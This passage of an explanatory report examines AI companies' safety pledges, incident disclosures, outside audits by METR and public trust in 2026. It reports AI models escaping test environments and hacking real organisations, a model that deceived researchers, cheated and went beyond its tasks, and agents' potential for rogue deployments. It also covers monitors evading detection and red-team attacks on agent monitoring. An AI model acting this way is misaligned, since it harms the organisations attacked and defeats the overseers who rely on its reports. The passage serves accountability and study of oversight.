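- Google DeepMind's 2024 framework provided for putting development or deployment on hold, or taking other precautions, if a model approached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready.
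- Meta's 2025 framework called for stopping development of a model that reached its critical threshold.

By July 2026, the AI Safety Index's reviewers had concluded that all four companies had weakened or dropped such commitments. Axios reported that the panel called this "moving the goalposts".

The argument about competitors deserves some weight, because if the most careful company stops while the others continue, less careful people may build the same dangerous model a few months later. Withdrawing a pledge openly is also more honest than keeping it on the website and ignoring it.

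Anthropic already had competitors when it pledged in 2023 to pause, and such a promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company. A company that gives up the promise because its rivals won't stop has shown that the promise depended on conditions it had not stated. Outsiders who relied on the promise, including any policymaker who thought legislation could wait, had a weaker commitment than they supposed.

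The retreat also fits poorly with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case, because it is hard to see how a company could keep that promise without some point at which it stops. Anthropic did explain its change, as the Seoul text requires.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

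In the tests, Claude was supposed to attack fictional targets. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left an outside partner's test environment connected. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its investigation, found the three incidents on the second, and notified the affected organisations the following Monday.

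The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. An outsider would not have learned of the incidents from a system card, or from testing the public versions of the models, which have safeguards that Anthropic had left off for these tests. This is the strongest argument for self-reporting, because without it the public might never have found out.

But Anthropic had had that evidence for months. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the company searched only after a rival's disclosure. Its first search also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found the omission in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing an outside investigation.

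Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. In a second, longer assessment, Anthropic revised both its count and its description of what had happened.

| | Report of 30 July | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
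| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Incidents found | Three | Four |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than to misalignment | Misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness |
| One model's decision to stop its attack | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since it carried on in most reruns |

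In July Anthropic had mostly accepted what the models wrote in their reasoning. Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, so the company treated the attacks as honest mistakes. For the later assessment, researchers reran the models from points partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

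Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, because the second account makes the company look considerably worse than the first. It acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Still, the account more comfortable for Anthropic came out first. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) appeared the day after Anthropic's report, well before the correction was published. Anthropic blamed the overconfident July analysis on its wish to disclose quickly. That is a fair excuse, and it points to a tradeoff, since a rule that demands fast reports will get some wrong ones. Readers should probably treat a company's first explanation of an incident as provisional,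 especially if it flatters the company.

The all-clear from the larger search also calls for some caution. Anthropic relied on Claude to review the flagged transcripts. In the same assessment, Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. It is reassuring that the search caught all four known incidents, but METR had not finished its investigation when Anthropic published the result.

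Information about Anthropic's models also came from outside the company. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the institute had run the test itself, it could report the actions without waiting for Anthropic to search its files.

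### When safety cost a company something

A company's willingness to give something up is better evidence of its commitment to safety than a pledge. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some for GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety".

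That sentence describes a much looser rule than a threshold, since it depends on what OpenAI's leaders feel. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, and it launched Astra in September. Outsiders could see that the company had slowed down, but they had a much harder time judging whether the model had met the old standard by the launch or the standard had changed.

Later that month OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned an October launch. In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The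 Wall Street Journal*.

The decision probably cost OpenAI money. Gangwar wrote that the company had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help, which customers value. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. By December a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so the extra time may have produced a better-behaved model.

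The decision to hold the model back is limited evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because commercial self-interest would also have favoured it. A model that ignores instructions and lies about its work is a bad product, and OpenAI had plenty of other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. A harder test would be whether it holds back a model that delights its customers but might help a few of them do something terrible.

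Anthropic paused some training as well. Fortune (2026) observed that both companies were by then competing to look the most responsive to safety concerns, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a rival. This competition could do some good, since a pause reduces risk whatever the motive, but it may not continue once public attention moves on.

The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because companies have good reason to publicise a model they shelved over safety concerns and little reason to publicise a launch that went ahead over staff objections. Outsiders may therefore know of several times when a company put safety first, but not how often it didn't.

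### What departing staff reveal

Former employees can fill in some of that missing record. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of its computing power and dissolved when its two leaders left, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team broke up in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage, who had seen self-governance from the inside, later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for outside audits.

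David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. Few people knew better how OpenAI's published account compared with what happened inside the company. Less than a month before leaving, he was advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his departure.

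Robinson explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* and told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (as quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*), and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup so that one person's error can't cause a disaster.

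He also gave details that no system card would include. He said that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, and that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. 新智元 also relays his account of a later failure, in which a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but didn't stop the run, which staff ended two and a half hours later.

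Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", a line that appears in both Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). The widely quoted passages do not accuse OpenAI of falsifying a safety report. His complaint could be valid even if all 12 reports were accurate, because a report can describe a model's test results correctly and still give readers little information about whether the staff had time to think about them.

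OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports the claim that it holds back models. Pusateri also promised better security in testing, more work with outside evaluators and faster detection of worrying behaviour. He didn't address Robinson's point about expertise, which OpenAI could have rebutted easily by naming a few safety engineers from other industries.

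Bot Mutiny listed other disclosures from around the same time. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed were OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, and it had notified a sixth Australian government site. OpenAI did not yet know everything its agents had done, so any report it published then would have been incomplete.

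Testimony from people who quit is a biased sample, because contented employees rarely write essays about leaving. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and some online commenters argued that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should reveal how much stock they hold. These are fair questions about motive, but they don't bear on whether the alarm went unheeded for two and a half hours. People who aren't leaving have also voiced concern. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 while warning of a real risk that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI very soon.

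Employees take a bigger risk when they reveal more than an opinion. Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Its spokesperson said that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust that the company's work requires, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the kind of information the three had handled matters a great deal. Most people would side with OpenAI if it was a recipe for training a model, but they might side with the researchers if it was evidence of a danger that the company had not disclosed. OpenAI did not say which it was, and outsiders had no way to find out.

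## What outside evaluators find when companies let them in

Much of what is publicly known about independent audits at frontier AI companies comes from METR, though it calls its work reviews or assessments. Most of those it published between October 2025 and November 2026 concerned Anthropic. METR usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but often found that Anthropic's written argument did not prove it.

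### How an audit runs

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, which is the question the auditor will try to answer. METR's questions have ranged from whether one section of a risk report was sound to what danger AI agents posed at four companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions.

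The two sides also agree on how much access the auditor gets. An auditor may only read a confidential version of a document, or may interview staff, study data on training and computing power, and test unreleased models. This access is risky for the company because a leak could help a rival or a criminal. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, and they discuss it by codename. In August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen a key to public models and that attackers had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

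The auditor then checks the company's claims against the material behind them, asks for whatever is missing and, if the terms allow, runs tests. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria. An auditor who only repeats the company's tests tends to miss the same problems the company missed.

The company reads the evaluator's draft before publication. It needs to be able to correct factual errors, but it can also use the opportunity to press for kinder conclusions. Sometimes the company changes its own document as well. In May 2026 METR handled such changes by publishing two reviews, one of Anthropic's report as METR had received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommended the first. Readers could therefore see the errors METR had found in Anthropic's original report.

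The company may also ask for redactions to the public report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that directors, executives and sometimes regulators should receive the full version. They also want each conclusion to expire when the facts behind it change, which can happen within weeks. A METR review from 5 November 2026 covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but METR had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

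### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict but deserve very different amounts of confidence, depending on the auditors' access and independence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
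| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the company | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines a fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

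No auditor can yet rule out that a frontier AI company has deceived it about something important. A favourable AAL-1 audit means roughly that competent outsiders found the company's account believable, assuming the company was honest with them. That is useful, but it is much less than most people would take "independently audited" to mean.

The top two levels face both technical and organisational obstacles. Brundage and colleagues recommend that funders pay for research into them and that the leading companies take part in early trials. Three of the paper's many co-authors worked at METR, including Chris Painter, now its president, so METR helped design a scale that others may use to judge its work. The scale places the best audits of the time at its lowest level, however, so the three did not design it to flatter METR.

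### Low risk and weak arguments

METR's assessments became more ambitious over the thirteen months, though not in a straight line.

| Published | Question | What METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Could Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage? | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus extra evidence | Risk very low, with doubts about parts of the argument |
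| March 2026 | The same question for Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Risk low, with a call for deeper analysis |
| 8 May 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research? | The report and some non-public evidence | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| 19 May 2026 | Could AI agents act against the companies running them? | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations |
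| 20 October 2026 | Could misaligned Anthropic models cause a catastrophe? | Anthropic's internal risk report | Risk probably low, but the argument "far from adequate" |
| 5 November 2026 | How much has AI sped up Anthropic's research, and how dangerous is that? | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Risk low in July, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Anthropic published the first report in the series as practice for obligations it might later impose on itself, along with an internal review and one from METR. That report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed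 the risk estimate but questioned some of the reasoning. Anthropic and METR both revised their texts during the process. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review, and it wanted outsiders to do their own assessments as well as check the company's.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) followed the same plan. It describes Anthropic's evidence as generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. METR again accepted that the risk was low, according to an automated summary by PulseAugur, but worried that Anthropic might have missed some misaligned behaviour.

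In May, METR distinguished much more sharply between Anthropic's conclusion and its argument. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the work.

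METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Opus 4.6 had also been available for some time without anyone publicly reporting that it had automated a whole field of research.

METR's tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusion that one model was too weak to be dangerous in this way. But the weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning could carry over to its assessment of a stronger model, where they may well lead to the wrong conclusion. The audit was useful mainly because METR pointed out this risk and recommended a larger survey with better questions.

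Even so, some of the evidence remained undisclosed. Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey. METR (2026) had seen some of this material through other projects but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep it from the public.

Eleven days later METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. METR chose its own question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, rather than checking one company's argument. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence to approve.

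METR examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside a company. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), it concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR drew on 44 documented incidents of misalignment and found that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

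The finding is consistent with METR's other verdicts, because a small unauthorised operation is far less serious than a catastrophe. But METR reached a more worrying conclusion when it chose the question itself than when it assessed Anthropic's arguments. One case cannot show that the choice of question caused the difference, but it is still a good reason not to let companies decide what auditors ask.

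METR's October 2026 review was lighter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

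Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities won't last long, because Anthropic is working to remove those limits. The public also learns little from it about how well the company manages danger, since a weak model would probably be safe even with poor safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The missing examples would have changed a careful reader's opinion of Anthropic's safety record, although people often assume that companies redact trade secrets with no bearing on safety.

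Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to its feedback and kept their conclusions. Letting through some harsh criticism counts in Anthropic's favour, but it does not show what the company would have done with a review that found the risk to be high.

### A factor of two and the missing evidence

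METR had far more information for its study of automated research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

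METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

The estimate depends heavily on how one analyses the scores. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. AP (2026)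 summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

The exact figure mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this danger, and its public case depended on the speed-up being below a factor of two. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the confidential version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

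The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because most readers would have assumed a number well below 2. An auditor could notice the problem because it had both versions, whereas someone grading the public report had only one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. The low risk does not rule this out, because a company sets an early-warning threshold so that it will act while the risk is still low.

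The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), begins with a notice about redactions. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

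Anthropic's reason is respectable. If a rival learned how to double the pace of its research, two companies would be moving at a speed that worries many safety researchers. But the information is also commercially valuable, and Anthropic would have wanted to keep it secret even if it did not care about safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed, and METR had the power only to describe the redactions, not to overrule them.

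The redactions leave readers with the benchmark analysis, the part most sensitive to method. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

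The inspection seems to have changed the inspectors' minds. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team ended up at two times, which suggests it was not just confirming what it already believed. Mowshowitz was unimpressed by their surprise, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing in public. Still, it is useful to know that sceptics came round to the companies' view after seeing the private data.

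### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access", as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised the month before. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see the evidence and report their conclusions.

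Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, set out the main terms:

- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot block them.
- Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models.
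- METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Boero (2026) put Anthropic's loss of its veto in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This is probably the most important change, because any favourable review is less convincing when the company could have vetoed it. The right to criticise redactions is also valuable, because although Anthropic can still hide a fact, METR can embarrass it for doing so for a bad reason.

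METR had published its own rules for this work, *Our approach to risk assessment*, the day before. They cover what METR may tell readers about redactions, and METR relied on them for the notice at the top of its November study. That study doesn't show how well the new terms work, because METR began it in August and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the much narrower categories announced in October. Even the new categories might have let Anthropic redact the missing evidence, since they include material that would help a rival, which could easily cover the design of a model.

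The access also depends on the goodwill of staff. Anthropic said that it encourages them to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, but an employee can still forget to mention something or decide that an awkward document is not relevant. Six people inside the company are more likely to notice such a gap than a reviewer with a single report, though they have to know enough to ask about it.

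### Whether METR is independent enough

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considered the comparison absurd and concluded that METR was not a meaningful check. The essay appeared on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms.

Gyges' most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which seems sensible even if one disagrees with the rest of the essay.

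The financial ties are less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell use of their models. Gyges puts their value in the millions of dollars. Gyges also links METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit AI work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded both the organisation that METR emerged from and a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

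METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubted that METR had more than a handful of relevant staff. That was unfair, because METR lists more than two dozen technical staff, but they also study other companies and develop new tests. *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development.

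Finally, METR has no legal power. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot turn away its supervisors. Gyges expects METR's staff to keep this in mind when they write.

METR's policies partly protect its independence. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from frontier AI company employees, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It has many donors, including the UK AI Security Institute, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This funding means it could survive losing one company's goodwill. It could also hire more people, but getting experts who have no friends in the industry would still take time.

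The best reply to the charge of capture, though, is METR's record. METR called Anthropic's central argument "far from adequate", and published that criticism under terms that allowed Anthropic to suppress it. It also reported that a host company might have crossed a threshold the company said it had not reached. A captured auditor would be unlikely to do either. Outside scrutiny also exposed a problem before METR had written anything, because Anthropic found its fourth unauthorised intrusion while gathering files for METR's investigation.

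The record is a limited defence against concerns about social ties. Amodei had been warning about AI speeding up AI research since September, so METR's main finding did Anthropic no obvious harm, and some investors may have liked it. Social ties may also have subtler effects than a softened verdict. Readers of the report couldn't tell if a friendly auditor had accepted an explanation that a stranger would have investigated further.

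Gyges is right about legal authority. Anthropic could end METR's access, though not quietly, and the public would then have to guess why. Voluntary access can produce excellent information while it lasts, but only a legal duty could guarantee that it continues when the findings become damaging to the company.

METR's independence matters more when Anthropic redacts more. If METR could publish all its evidence, anyone could check its reasoning, whatever social ties its staff had. When the best evidence is missing, readers have to rely on METR's judgment, which those ties could bias. Readers have to take more on trust in the November study than in any of METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic.

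*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion from the state of the science. Accountants apply settled rules to standard claims, but AI companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that risk. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, many of them need to see it and debate it, and one evaluator's private judgment cannot replace that debate.

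This is a strong reason not to treat an audit as a seal of approval, but a weaker reason to do without audits. In November, the alternative to METR's partial account was Anthropic's own. Without METR, the public would still have had the sentence about "not yet" reaching a factor of two, and no reason to doubt it.

### Other evaluators

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into in July. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help when evaluators have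 friends at the company, because a second evaluator with different friends could rerun them.

Some outside evaluators try to break a company's safeguards instead of reviewing its arguments. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and published the results in March 2026. In October, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Such findings are easier to trust than an estimate of catastrophic risk, because the company can confirm that an attack works and then test whether its fix works.

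The UK AI Security Institute is closer to the bank supervisor in Amodei's comparison, since its staff work for a government and run their own tests, such as the one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. But it is not a fully independent check on METR's work, because it partners with METR and helps fund it.

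## What opinion surveys show about trust in AI companies

Most Americans doubt that AI companies will act responsibly, but few have a settled opinion of any particular company. Most also strongly support outside safety checks, though polls provide little evidence about whether those checks would change their minds.

### How much people trust AI companies

In February 2026, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

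The figure for companies was also 59% in 2024, because opposite shifts in the two parties offset each other. Distrust rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Views of the government changed more, with doubts rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats and falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two surveys, so some of the change probably reflects opinions of him.

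The term "US companies" could include a bank that runs a chatbot. Anthropic (2026) asked specifically about AI companies in a survey conducted by the polling firm YouGov in November and December 2025. Only 15% of the 51,993 respondents, all aged 16 or over, trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on its industry. But the survey was also useful to the company, which has proposed mandatory independent testing, because 71% of respondents wanted government involved in AI.

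Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

So far, people have not come to trust AI more as they have become familiar with it. In June 2026, 68% of adults considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025, but Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that trust in the technology was still low and had hardly changed. The heaviest users in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies more than other people did, but they may have become heavy users because they already trusted the companies.

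The polling firm Morning Consult has found higher net trust in individual AI brands than in AI companies generally. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 1,048 adults in which people who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 percentage points. For the federal government, the gap was 28 points. But when Morning Consult asked in April whether people trusted individual brands to do the right thing, trust exceeded distrust by an average of 8.5 points across ten AI brands. This may be because people feel warmer towards a product they use than towards an industry they read about.

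Most people had no opinion of the typical AI brand, including 73% for Anthropic and 80% for xAI. Opinions of the companies' leaders were similarly unformed. Only 12% agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

Trust in the brands does not follow the safety grades closely. Google's Gemini was the most trusted, with trust about 23 points above distrust. The margin for Anthropic, which has a higher grade, was about 8 points. Much of the gap is due to fame, since about twice as many people had an opinion of Gemini, but Gemini was still slightly ahead among people with an opinion. The least trusted brand was xAI, which also has a low safety grade, an F.

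People in many other countries are far more trusting than Americans. Morning Consult found that trust in ChatGPT exceeded distrust by 18 points in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada, but by 72 points in India and 80 in Nigeria. Some of that difference may come from who answers surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns of this in a separate University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, whose Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated.

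Trust in government regulation, the obvious alternative to self-governance, also varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was highest in Singapore (81%) and lowest in the United States (31%), so many Americans who distrust AI companies probably also distrust the government to regulate them.

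### Opinion after September 2026

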